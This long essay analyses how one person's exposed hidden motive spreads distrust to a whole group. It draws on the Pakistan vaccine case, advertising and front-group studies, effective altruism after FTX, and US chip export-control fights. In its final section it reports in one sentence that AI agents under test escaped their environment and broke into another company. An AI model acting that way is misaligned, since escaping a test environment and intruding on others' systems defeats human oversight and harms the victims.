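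The 23% to 39% is therefore a difference between districts, not a national decline. If parents everywhere had lost the same amount of trust, the subtraction would have cancelled out the loss. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination looked much the same before and after the article, which suggests that most of the damage was where the Taliban had sympathisers.

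Parents in those places also became warier of other medicine, and were less likely to take a sick child to a formal medical worker and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant. Polio increased as well. After the revelation, a district one standard deviation above another in Islamist support had about 0.8 more cases per year, when the average district had 0.9. The estimate is rough because Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann had only four years of figures and could not separate the cases in early 2011 from those after July.

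Distrust had spread well beyond Afridi's team. Pakistan has an official corps of women who visit homes to vaccinate children and advise on family planning. It had about 110,000 members in 2014, almost none of whom could have had anything to do with Afridi.

### Could something else explain the fall?

The comparison would be misleading if vaccination had already been falling faster in the Islamist strongholds. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found no such trend among children born too early for the news to matter. The result also held after they accounted for mothers' education, access to health services, local armed conflict, and economic conditions, estimated from each district's brightness in satellite images.

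The fall probably wasn't caused by vaccinators no longer visiting those districts, because official records showed no difference in how the number and size of vaccination drives changed in the two kinds of district. The fall was also about 3 points larger for girls than for boys for the first doses of polio vaccine and of the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. That gap fits the rumour that vaccines would sterilise girls in particular, and it is hard to explain by absent vaccinators, who would have missed girls' brothers too.

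Parents might instead have been afraid of the Taliban. But a campaign of killing health workers began only in July 2012, just as the study period ended, and the survey left out the worst-affected region. Vaccination fell more in districts with more fighting, but the link mostly disappeared once Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann accounted for Islamist support. They conclude that parents' beliefs probably mattered more than intimidation.

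### The revelation or the propaganda?

It matters to the adviser's colleagues whether parents were reacting to the news itself or to how the Taliban used it. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann found that vaccination fell most where people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings, and where more people both relied on religious leaders for news and supported the Taliban. Mainstream Pakistani media covered the CIA's campaign thoroughly, so if the news alone had done the damage, vaccination should have fallen most where people followed those media instead.

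They call this evidence suggestive because it comes from a 2013 survey, and the events may already have changed where people got their news. Their main estimate combines the effects of the revelation and the propaganda it fed, so nobody can say how large the fall would have been with only one of them. The Taliban had accused vaccinators of conspiracy for years, but had never had an example as convincing as Afridi's. Similarly, a critic who has long claimed that chip limits are a cover for fear of runaway AI could use the adviser's essay to make that claim far more convincing than another speech would.

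The damage also faded. Children born after the middle of 2012 showed a smaller fall in vaccination, at about the time that vaccinators began working with local religious leaders and carrying religious books and videos that endorsed vaccines. These endorsements may have helped because they came from people whom the doubtful parents already trusted, though the timing doesn't prove it. But Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite research on two older medical abuses after which distrust lasted for generations. These were the Tuskegee study, in which American researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, and French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa.

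### How far the comparison goes

The figures of 23% and 39% can't be used to forecast what would happen to AI safety advocates, because the adviser's case differs from the CIA's in most of the ways that would affect the size of the damage. The CIA used medicine as cover for a military operation, whereas the adviser's military argument was sincere. The CIA was also a foreign agency acting without the local authorities' knowledge, and it misled parents who had let its workers inject their children. Trusting the wrong vaccinator could harm a child, which is far more serious than a senator losing half an hour to the wrong expert. And few lobbyists in Washington have as much influence over their listeners as the Taliban had over some of these parents.

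The pattern seems more likely to carry over than the numbers. People who had done nothing wrong were trusted less because they did the same kind of work as the people exposed, and the loss was greatest among those already inclined to believe the accuser. If the same happened after the journalist's report, advocates trying to win over the senators most hostile to them would suffer most.

People at risk of this damage can also object to the practice that causes it. In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Obama to protest the use of vaccination for spying, and the White House later announced that the CIA had pledged to stop. AI safety advocates who are open about their fears have a similar reason to object if their colleagues hide theirs.

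### Misleading advertisements

Distrust can spread even when nobody is campaigning to spread it. In the studies published as *The Defensive Consumer*, Darke and Ritchie (2007) found that people who had been deceived by one advertisement thought less of later ones, even when these came from another company or region, were for another kind of product or made another type of claim. Companies with better products suffered too. In a news release, Florida State University (2007), where Darke worked, described the result as cynicism about all advertising, including advertising that makes no false claims.

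Darke and Ritchie call the process defensive stereotyping. The first deception makes consumers think worse of advertising and marketing as a whole, and they then judge the next advertisement by that low opinion. Darke and Ritchie cite a real complaint from a customer who saw a discount offer on printers and discovered in the shop that they were refurbished. The offer was genuine, but the seller left out something the customer would have wanted to know, much as the adviser did. The seller's omission hid a defect in what was on offer, which hers did not.

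Consumers' distrust may spread even when they don't suspect deliberate deception. Darke, Ashworth and Main (2010), in *Great expectations and broken promises*, found that when a product fell short of what people had been led to expect, their distrust could extend to unrelated products and companies. By that reasoning, the more convinced the adviser let senators become that she was a conventional defence expert, the more she harmed other advocates.

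Most people already have an opinion of advertising, so the experimenters knew which group the deceived consumers would blame. The senator's reaction is harder to predict because he could associate the adviser with more than one group. If he groups her with people who worry about AI, he may put off the visitor with the safety tests but still welcome her colleague who studies missiles. If he groups her with people who want chip limits, he may put off the colleague instead. A journalist who calls her an "AI doomer" or a "China hawk" in a headline could determine which group he chooses.

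### Front groups and their sponsors

Advocates with no opinions in common can still have the same donor. *The Influence of Corporate Front-Group Stealth Campaigns* (Pfau, Haigh and colleagues, 2007) tested how exposure affects a campaign's sponsors. A front group is an organisation that campaigns on behalf of companies while hiding their interest, often behind a name that suggests the opposite of its aims. For example, the National Wetlands Coalition, whose sponsors included ExxonMobil, opposed limits on building on wetlands. The study also used Citizens for Better Medicare, whose sponsors included the drug company Merck, and Keep America Beautiful, whose sponsors included PepsiCo.

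They recruited 204 students at three universities in the American Midwest, all of whom favoured government action on the issue they were assigned, such as protecting wetlands. The students first rated the issue, the group and one of its sponsors. Two weeks later they read a press release from the group, and a week after that a news story revealing who was behind the group and what it wanted. The table gives average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

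| What the students rated | At the start | After the press release | After the exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government action on the issue | 5.57 | 5.31 | 5.52 |
| Credibility of the front group | 4.78 | 5.15 | 4.18 |
| Credibility of the sponsor | 5.15 | 5.26 | 4.63 |

The press release changed the students' views on the issue until they learned who was behind it, when their views returned almost to where they had started. By the earlier odds calculation, this is roughly how listeners should respond when they discover that a speaker's statement was weak evidence. But the students also trusted the group less than they had before hearing from it, and they trusted the sponsor less too, although the group alone had issued the press release.

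If donors who fear extinction set up an organisation called Americans for Chip Security and a newspaper traced the money to them, this evidence suggests that the donors would lose credibility along with the organisation. If they also paid for the visitor's work on safety tests, he might lose credibility too. Pfau and colleagues didn't test whether the damage spreads that far, because the students rated no other groups. They also had no comparison group that never read the exposure, so some of the change may have come from asking the same students the same questions three times.

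Another part of the experiment comes closer to measuring spillover. A week before the press release, 116 of the students read a general warning about groups that disguise their interests, while the other 88 read an unrelated article. The warned students were more resistant to the press release's argument. Their support for government action averaged 5.45 afterward, compared with 5.13 among the rest, but they rated the front groups no lower than the other students did.

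A widely read article claiming that AI safety advocates hide their motives might work in the same way. A senator could be as friendly as ever to the next advocate but harder to convince, and the advocate might never learn why. The experiment can't show whether such a warning would also make listeners resist an honest advocate, because all three groups were hiding something. The effect was also modest, even though the students had over 600 words to read and time to think about them.

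### Effective altruism after FTX

The collapse of FTX lets us check whether a real scandal damaged effective altruism, a movement that matters to AI safety. FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange, failed in November 2022, and a jury convicted its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, of fraud a year later. He had publicly promoted the movement and was one of its largest donors. His offence had nothing to do with hiding a fear of AI, but it was far worse than the adviser's silence, so if the public had barely noticed his connection with the movement, it would be unlikely to notice hers.

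*How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA?* (2023), a forum post collecting surveys from the months after the collapse, reports that about 99% of Americans who knew of effective altruism did not mention FTX when asked about it. Their attitudes remained positive and may have improved. Of 233 students who had heard of the movement, 13 mentioned FTX or its founder. *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* (2023) found no dramatic rise in awareness of the movement between May 2022 and October 2023, so the scandal had not introduced it to the public.

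The most detailed later survey is by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and their funders. It questioned about 5,600 American adults between February and April 2025. About 12% said they had heard of effective altruism, but 8% said the same of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", a term the researchers had made up. When asked to explain effective altruism, only 1% to 2% showed that they knew what it was. Of those who did, between 65% and 70% had a positive view of it and between 20% and 28% a negative one, depending on how strictly the researchers judged the explanations.

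Those who had also heard of FTX liked the movement less. Under the stricter test, they gave it an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. In a reply to readers, one of the researchers warned against concluding that the scandal would lower everyone's opinion by a similar amount if they knew about it, because some people may have heard of effective altruism only through the scandal and never had a good opinion to lose. The numbers are also small, since one or two per cent of 5,600 is between 56 and 112 people. In the previous year's survey, *Pulse 2024*, 51% of those who passed the stricter test were positive and 38% were negative. The 2025 figures were much better, but the researchers could not distinguish the change from chance.

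People inside the movement reacted more strongly. In December 2022, Rethink Priorities found that members' average satisfaction with the movement had fallen by 0.5 to 1 point on a ten-point scale, to about 7.5. More than 30% said they had substantially lost trust in its leaders or public figures. Of 951 members who rated their satisfaction both before and after the collapse, 43% gave a lower rating afterwards and 4% a higher one. Members knew what had happened and who was involved, and many had relied on the leaders' judgement.

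Senators and their staff fall between these two groups. The 2023 forum post mentions claims that people in policy were unusually alarmed by FTX. It calls this plausible, although one of its writers guessed that members who work in policy overestimate how much outsiders care about the movement's troubles. No survey in the series covered congressional staff. The 2025 survey found that people who had attended highly ranked universities were more likely than other university attendees to know about effective altruism, and such people are common in policy work. A scandal can therefore matter in the few hundred offices that an advocate needs to reach, even if it doesn't change the average voter's opinion.

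Public memory of the scandal was fading by 2025, when 16% of adults had heard of FTX, down 3 points from the previous year. All of these surveys came before the 2026 attacks on effective altruism, which reached a larger audience.

### How much should one case change beliefs about a group?

If a senator finds out that an adviser hid a motive, it is reasonable for him to trust people like her somewhat less, because he has learned that they sometimes do this. How much less should depend on how many such people he has already known.

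Suppose his impression of AI safety advocates is equivalent to having known ten of them, one of whom turned out to be hiding a motive. He would put the chance that the next one is hiding something at 10%. Then the journalist publishes the adviser's essay. He has now in effect known eleven, of whom two hid a motive, and 2 ÷ 11 is about 18%. In general,

new estimate = (concealers known before + 1) ÷ (advocates known before + 1).

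If he had known a hundred advocates, ten of whom hid their motives, the same essay would have raised his estimate only from 10% to 11%. So a single exposure does the most damage among listeners who know the fewest advocates. AI safety is a young cause, and many legislators have met hardly anyone who works on it.

Even the rise to 18% should make the next advocate only a little less persuasive. In the earlier odds example, the senator's belief reached 73% on a neutral expert's word but only 45% on the word of somebody who wanted the limits regardless. On a stranger's word, it should reach 68% if he thinks there is a 10% chance that the stranger wants the limits regardless, and 65% if he thinks the chance is 18%. A senator who stops answering emails from everyone in the field is reacting much more strongly than that difference warrants, unless he gets so many meeting requests that a slight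 doubt is enough to decide between them.

The calculation also treats the adviser as if the journalist had picked her at random from all the advocates. Opponents of the chip limits would instead search the old essays of as many advocates as they could and publicise the worst essay they found. As with the adviser's ten archives, the senator would learn only that they had found something, which he might well have expected.

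The table shows what he should believe about the next advocate in each case if his initial estimate is 10%. It assumes the search would uncover any hidden motive. In the last column, he also learns that everyone else who was searched was hiding nothing.

| Advocates searched | He hears only about the adviser | He hears the full results |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 18% |
| 5 | 16% | 13% |
| 20 | 13% | 7% |
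| 100 | 11% | 2% |

If the opponents investigated twenty people and found only her, an honest report of the search would improve the reputation of AI safety advocates. Most listeners never hear how many people the opponents investigated, so they are likely to treat a selected case as a random one and shift their estimate all the way to 18%.

Repetition can mislead listeners further. A listener who mistook ten articles about the adviser's essay for reports about ten different advocates would conclude that 11 of 20 advocates had hidden a motive, and would put the chance that the next one was hiding one at 55%. Pakistani parents could likewise hear about Afridi from many clerics, while nobody had any reason to tell them about vaccinators who had no hidden motive.

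A search of old essays can also err in the other direction, because it can't find a motive that an advocate never wrote down. Some advocates who appear to have hidden nothing may just have been more careful than the adviser. If the senator thinks most hidden motives never come out, he should give less weight to a clean record than the last column does, and the adviser's case should worry him more.

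## What happened when chip export controls were called a cover for extinction fears?

The adviser is invented, but since 2023 critics on the left and the right have made the same accusation about real limits on selling AI chips to China, claiming that people who fear human extinction were behind the limits. Much of their evidence concerns who funded whom and who worked where. This is weaker evidence than the adviser's essay, in which she gives her main reason in her own words.

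Critics who call the controls a cover for extinction fears are claiming that the security argument for them is a pretext. Showing that some people who make that argument fear extinction isn't enough to prove the claim.

### The controls of October 2022

In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced chips and the machines that make them. Many commentators attributed this to protectionism and hostility towards China. Jacobin's *Longtermists Are Pushing a New Cold War With China* (2023) claimed that public documents showed another influence. It said that longtermists, who give great moral weight to the distant future, had been "key players" in the decision after years of quietly pressing the White House. Jacobin is a socialist magazine that saw the controls as part of a new cold war, so it had a political reason to discredit them but no commercial one.

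According to Jacobin, the longtermists feared that authoritarian governments would get hold of advanced AI. This fear is hard to separate from an ordinary security argument. One official may want to keep AI from the Chinese government to protect humanity, and another to protect Taiwan. They disagree about the size of the danger but worry about the same government. The adviser's motive is easier to distinguish from a security argument, because she mainly wants companies to stop racing, and American companies worry her too.

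Many people also supported the controls for more conventional reasons. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, writes that restricting China's access to American AI chips was a central aim of US technology policy from the first Trump administration through the Biden administration. Longtermists could therefore have influenced the timing or details of the 2022 controls without being the reason they existed.

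The clearest evidence of influence concerns Jason Matheny. He was the founding director of a research centre at Georgetown University, then oversaw technology and national security policy in the Biden White House, and later became head of RAND, a large think tank. According to Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023), the Georgetown centre started with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation close to effective altruism and financed by a Facebook co-founder and his wife. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* (2025) reports that in October 2023 Matheny told an internal meeting that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls".

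He said this a year after the controls that Jacobin described, and the head of a think tank has some reason to play up its influence when he speaks to his own staff. Even if the remark is accurate, it shows that RAND had influence but not why it wanted controls.

### Advisers paid by a foundation

Politico's article was mainly about Congress. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three main allies on AI legislation each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. The main policy in dispute was a proposal to make companies get a licence before they worked on advanced AI, which is separate from licences for exporting chips.

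Open Philanthropy and Horizon didn't deny the funding or the placements, but they disagreed with their critics about what these meant. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, feared the network would distract lawmakers from present harms such as bias and misinformation. She also thought licensing would protect a few leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, from competition. Horizon replied that it didn't pursue particular policies or select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risks. According to a 2022 document found by Politico, the fellowship would consider candidates who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophic risks, but didn't expect them to hold any particular worldview.

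One episode came closer to concealment. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a RAND researcher whom Politico called a well-known effective altruist, emailed a detailed licensing proposal to members of a network of policy groups. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties, and asked the email's recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said this was because the proposal wasn't final. But Alstott wasn't hiding a fear of AI. That September he testified to a Senate panel about existential risks, and Republican senator Mitt Romney said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul".

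The adviser may have kept quiet because she expected senators to find her fear eccentric. Romney heard a similar fear from witnesses in an open hearing and took it seriously. He was only one senator, and he did not have to weigh chip sales against the danger, but his reaction is a reason to doubt that advocates always lose support when they are candid.

The critics Politico quoted also had something to gain from their accusations, though not money. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, said that Congress has a very short attention span for technology and might act only once. If he was right, concern about extinction took attention away from the harms he wanted Congress to address. He also complained that the influence was "all kind of hidden". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, called for "full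 disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He was talking about donors, but naming a fellow's donors doesn't establish what the fellow believes. The adviser could name all her funders without mentioning extinction, and a fellow paid by Open Philanthropy might think the fear of extinction is nonsense.

### Nvidia and the "doomers"

In 2023, critics said that fear of extinction would help the biggest AI companies, but in 2025 Nvidia, by then the world's biggest company, complained that this fear was bad for business.

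In January 2025 the departing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for sales of high-end chips and capped the computing power that foreign buyers could get. The Trump administration scrapped it within months. Nvidia called the rule "a self-defeating policy, based on doomer science fiction" in a statement quoted in Gizmodo's *Nvidia Is Not Happy With the Gain AI Act, Says As Much* (2025). "Doomer" is a usually insulting term for someone who expects AI to destroy humanity.

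Nvidia's real target was the GAIN AI Act, a bill Senator Jim Banks introduced in August 2025. It would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and certain other countries. Transformer's *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* (2025) explains that companies could still have exported chips no American customer wanted, as long as they didn't offer foreign buyers better prices. Tripp Mickle and Cade Metz of The New York Times reported that Nvidia was portraying such rules as left-wing paranoia spread by AI doomers, according to TipRanks' *Nvidia increases attacks on lawmakers pushing AI restrictions, NYT says* (2025). But the rules came from Republicans, and Transformer describes Banks as one of the leading China hawks in Congress.

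In Nvidia's phrase, "science fiction" implies that the fear is foolish, and "based on" implies that it is the real reason for the policy. A senator could therefore turn against the bill because he found the fear foolish or because he resented not being told about it. Either reaction would help Nvidia, but the difference matters to advocates deciding whether to be open about their motives.

Some of the bill's supporters did work for organisations known for worrying about extinction. Brian McGrail was policy lead at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of the non-profit that published the 2023 statement on extinction. He described the bill to Transformer as "America First, for AI", a phrase that would appeal to Republicans and doesn't mention extinction. But his organisation had made its concern about extinction public two years earlier, so Nvidia wasn't revealing a secret.

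The bill was also a strange choice for anyone who only wanted to slow AI down, because it could give American companies more chips to race with. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argued that every advanced chip sold abroad was one the United States couldn't use to accelerate its own research. Someone who shared the adviser's reasoning might still support the bill, but would have to accept that risk.

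Nvidia added that people feeding Congress "fake news" about chip supply were trying to overturn President Trump's AI Action Plan. But the plan called for denying advanced AI computing power to foreign adversaries, as David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, pointed out in testimony in June 2026. In April 2025 the Trump administration had also blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia made for China, before reversing itself. The same administration scrapped the rule that Nvidia blamed on doomers, so people can want at least some limits on chip sales without sharing the doomers' fears.

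The bill's supporters questioned Nvidia's motives in return. Chris MacKenzie, also of Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that he suspected the company was acting entirely out of self-interest. He said people should take its new claims "with a grain of salt" because it had denied that anyone was smuggling its chips. The leading AI companies had published no position on the bill, and he suggested this was because Nvidia could move a critic to the back of the queue for chips.

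### Fellows and export controls

Nvidia had mostly relied on a label, but the Washington Examiner gave evidence of a connection that Horizon had itself published. It found two profiles on Horizon's website that mentioned export controls. One was of a fellow at the House Foreign Affairs Committee whose work included "supporting export controls". The other was of a data scientist at the Bureau of Industry and Security, the office that grants export licences, who had studied whether export controls could reduce combined risks from AI and biology.

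Banks had also hosted a Horizon fellow. His office didn't reply when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped shape the GAIN AI Act. Congressional offices ignore many questions from reporters, so the silence is weak evidence that the fellow did.

The bill's sponsor had a Horizon fellow. The Examiner counted fifteen fellows in congressional offices, nine with Republicans and six with Democrats. If Horizon had placed them at random among the 535 members of Congress, with at most one per office, a given sponsor would have had less than a 3% chance of hosting one, so this sponsor's link to Horizon looks like strong evidence that the fellow mattered.

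But offices don't take fellows at random. A senator who cares about chips is more likely both to want an adviser who understands them and to write a bill about them. If only 40 offices do serious work on technology and all fifteen fellows went to those, the chance rises to about 38%, and the coincidence is no longer surprising. To learn whether the fellow influenced the bill, one would need drafts, emails or an account from somebody in the office.

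The Examiner also reported evidence that not all Horizon fellows share the fear of extinction. A person close to the institute said the fellows held a wide range of views about export controls and effective altruism. Some had published essays criticising apocalyptic arguments about AI. The story could still help Nvidia, because a lobbyist could cite the funding and leave out the essays.

### How the GAIN AI Act failed

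Nvidia attacked the supposed doomers while Congress was still debating the bill, but the Senate passed it as part of its version of the annual defence bill. The vote is weak evidence that the label didn't stop the bill, because a defence bill covers many subjects and senators who voted for it may not have thought about chips.

The measure failed later, when congressional leaders settled the final text. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported in early December that lawmakers had kept it out. Khawam attributes the decision to lobbying by Nvidia and the White House. A year later, according to Eastland, Banks told Jensen Huang at a hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill.

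The lobbyists had other arguments besides the one about doomers. David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, had pressed lawmakers to cut the measure because he thought it mattered more to keep Chinese companies dependent on American chips. Brookings' *Why the GAIN AI Act would undermine US AI preeminence* argued against the bill without questioning anyone's motives. It said the bill's definition of an order backlog was so vague that regulators could second-guess chipmakers for being cautious about delivery dates, and that the bill would benefit foreign competitors.

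Congressional leaders therefore had to consider the White House's opposition, an expensive campaign and ordinary objections to the policy. Neither Khawam nor Bloomberg Law says the word "doomer" decided the outcome. The label could have given a few Republicans an excuse for a decision they made for other reasons.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20. That month Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act, which borrows from the law on arms sales. Under the January 2026 version, as Khawam describes it, the Commerce Department would have to notify Congress at least 30 days before it licensed a sale of chips like the H200 to China, and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. The department would have to refuse a licence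 for the most advanced chips.

The outright ban was probably the greater threat to Nvidia. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions against arms sales under the older law and have never blocked a sale.

Over two days starting on 15 January, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill on X. Model Republic's *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (2026), published by the watchdog group The Midas Project, found that they used many of the same phrases. Two posts contained the same typo, a lower-case L in place of the capital I in "AI".

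The influencers' charge was mostly partisan. Several said that the bill came from Democrats, former Obama and Biden staff, or "Never Trumpers", meaning Republicans who refuse to support Trump. Three named Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader. Laura Loomer, one of the best known, listed Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the bill's supporters but objected to him as a Democrat. None of the passages Model Republic quoted mentions doomers or human extinction, so the episode is little evidence of how lawmakers respond when export controls are called a cover for extinction fears.

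The members of Mast's committee could also easily see that the partisan charge was wrong. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that the bill's sponsor and all fifteen co-sponsors were Republicans. A claim that someone privately fears extinction is much harder to check. Sacks nonetheless shared one of the attacks with the comment "Correct", though he may have meant only to endorse its argument about presidential power.

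On 21 January the committee approved Mast's bill by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. The same day, it approved a bill for a report on China's AI capabilities by 47 to 0. Even if the influencers had swayed all three members who did not vote for Mast's bill, they would have changed fewer than 7% of the votes.

Nobody has established who organised the posts or whether anyone paid for them. Model Republic noted that several of the accounts had links to campaigns by Influenceable, a public relations firm that has reportedly paid influencers for undisclosed political posts. It also noted that Nvidia stood to lose billions of dollars, but said it didn't know who was responsible. Mast accused his opponents of a hidden motive without proof that Nvidia had paid them, writing to the company on X that "you and your paid minions" were fighting to sell chips to Chinese military companies.

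Mast's stated reasons were military. He told the committee that Huang could sell as many chips as he liked if they were only for video games, but this was about "the future of military warfare". The month before, Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, had proposed a complete ban on selling the most advanced chips to China. Elizabeth Warren, who joined Banks in planning a Senate version of Mast's bill, also warned of the danger to national security, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *At AI Hearing, Warren Probes Witnesses on National Security, Economic Risks* (2026).

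These politicians disagree about many things and have little reason to help one another hide a fear of extinction. Advocates who do have that fear may have given them facts or draft language. But a senator can adopt an adviser's wording for his own reasons, without sharing her hidden motive.

Supporters and opponents of chip limits also have different commercial interests. Khawam points out that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while American AI developers compete with the Chinese companies that would use the chips. Amodei has compared selling the chips to China to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". He has warned of extinction, he cites national security, and his company would benefit from weaker Chinese competitors. All three would lead him to support the limits, so an outsider can't tell from his support how much each matters to him.

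### From the committee to the defence package

The bill made progress for months after the influencers attacked it. In July, Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* that the bill was about to be added to the Senate's defence bill, along with two related measures, the Match Act on chip-making equipment and the Chip Security Act on tracking where chips go.

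That month Huang was still urging policymakers not to let "science fiction" fears drive policy, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO to Washington* (2026). In September a trade association whose members include Nvidia, Google and OpenAI asked congressional leaders to keep the tracking requirement out of the defence bill. In the passages quoted by Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), the association argued that customers abroad would stop trusting American products, and it didn't mention doomers.

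In November a scandal damaged the other side. Huang admitted to an affair with a woman suspected of being a Chinese spy, whose Singapore company was under investigation for breaking export controls. He resigned as chief executive and returned after 11 days. According to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls* (2026), he denies that he ever believed she was a spy, or that Nvidia knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them. Lawmakers and advocates told Reuters that the news made Congress more likely to tighten the rules, Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Spy Allegations Likely To Spur Laws To Tighten China's Access* (2026) reported.

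On 3 December, shortly before Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee, its chairman gave the last approval needed to put all three measures in the final defence package. The AI OVERWATCH Act would now block sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months. Eastland wrote that the approval greatly increased the measures' odds of becoming law, since Congress has passed a defence package every year for half a century, but it hadn't yet passed this one.

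In this scandal, news about one person seems to have changed a policy's prospects. It can't have been the only cause, because the measures were already on their way into the defence bill in July. The Business Times also notes that Democrats were due to take control of both chambers in January 2027, which gave Republican leaders a reason to settle the terms before then.

Huang's case also differs from the adviser's because lawmakers learned something new about chips from it, which they would not from the adviser's essay. Huang conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, which is evidence of how well the existing rules work. According to The Business Times, his main argument against the controls, that they protect Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei from competition at home, survived the scandal.

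### Did the charge change anyone's mind?

None of these reports quotes a lawmaker who said he changed his view of chip controls because of an advocate's fear of extinction. One may have said so elsewhere or in private. But members of Congress do question motives in public. Warren said that Huang shouldn't be allowed to shape AI policy "to benefit his own personal bottom line", and Mast accused Nvidia of paying its defenders. If a Republican had felt misled by an advocate who feared extinction in 2025, he would have had Nvidia and the White House on his side when he said so.

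*In DC, a new wave of AI lobbyists gains the upper hand* (2024) reported that key lawmakers had toned down their warnings about AI after a lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta and joined by Nvidia. The lobbyists argued that AI was a business opportunity and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. They seem to have won these lawmakers over by changing the subject from extinction to competition, without having to show that anyone had hidden a motive.

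It is tempting to compare the two chip bills.

| | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH Act |
|---|---|---|
| Main charge about motives | Doomers were behind it | Democrats and Never Trumpers were behind it |
| First test after the charge | Passed the Senate | Passed a House committee, 42 to 2 |
| Final negotiations | Huang had just met Trump | Huang was under investigation by Congress |
| Result | Left out in December 2025 | Included in December 2026, not yet law |

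Two bills with so many differences are too few to isolate the effect of one insult, so their results don't show that calling people doomers works and calling them Democrats doesn't. Each bill passed its first test after the charge, and by the final negotiations the political situation had changed completely. The autumn of 2026 had also brought wider attacks on effective altruism.

A better comparison would use similar lawmakers, only some of whom had heard the charge. Nvidia's lobbyists presumably visited only some offices, so a researcher with the lobbyists' calendars could check whether support fell more in those offices. That comparison could still mislead, because lobbyists tend to visit members they think they can persuade, and those members might have changed their minds anyway.

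Both bills kept broad support for a time, which is evidence against a very large effect but doesn't rule out a moderate one. Suppose the accusation loses any bill five votes in the Senate. A bill with 75 supporters would still pass easily, while one with 53 would lose its majority. Limits on China's access to chips have unusually wide support, so an accusation that did them little harm could still defeat a proposal for safety tests that starts with a bare majority.

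There is less evidence about how later advocates were received. Politico's article didn't end Horizon's fellowships. Banks, who entered the Senate more than a year after the article appeared, hosted a fellow, and the conservative Heritage Foundation has recruited fellows too. Offices short of technical staff may have decided they needed the help wherever it came from. An office that turned a fellow away because of the article would probably have done so quietly, and neither newspaper reported how many did.

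## Did the 2026 attacks on effective altruism weaken support for AI safety?

Nvidia had used the word "doomer" to attack particular rules on chips, but in September 2026 Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism as a whole, telling a national audience that warnings about AI came from a rich and dangerous movement. Many of the people under attack had said publicly that AI might kill everyone, so critics could not accuse them of hiding that fear. Instead, critics accused them of concealing who paid them and how closely they worked together.

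### From a resignation to a campaign

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into another company, Hugging Face. On 8 September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, after three years of training large models, first at OpenAI and then there. *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse* (Duncan, 2026) quotes his resignation post, which said that AI's own developers sincerely thought it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post drew more than 100 million views, according to The Standard. Four days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon agreed with him.

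Conservatives on X asked whether the calls for an AI slowdown were a campaign. DataRepublican, a conservative blogger, recalls that people there began tracing the money behind those calls and repeatedly traced it to effective altruism. The blogger then announced a map of the movement's network.

The government joined the attacks within a week of the resignation. The Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from a "pretty dystopian" ideology (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). David Sacks, a Trump adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex". Trump called the danger from AI a hoax. By 17 September, the administration was casting effective altruists as the enemy, according to *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme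 campaign* (Gold, 2026).

The New York Post called the movement a "group of woke elitists", then ran a story about the love life of Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) points out that the story barely discussed his work.

A memo against the movement also began to circulate in the White House. Its author was a political adviser to Trump who didn't work there, according to *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026), though AFP later called it a White House memo. He accused effective altruists of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to their concern for farmed animals, and named Amodei as one of the people who built their network. He also listed veganism, abortion and civil rights for "digital minds", but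 didn't directly tie any of them to Amodei.

### What was already public

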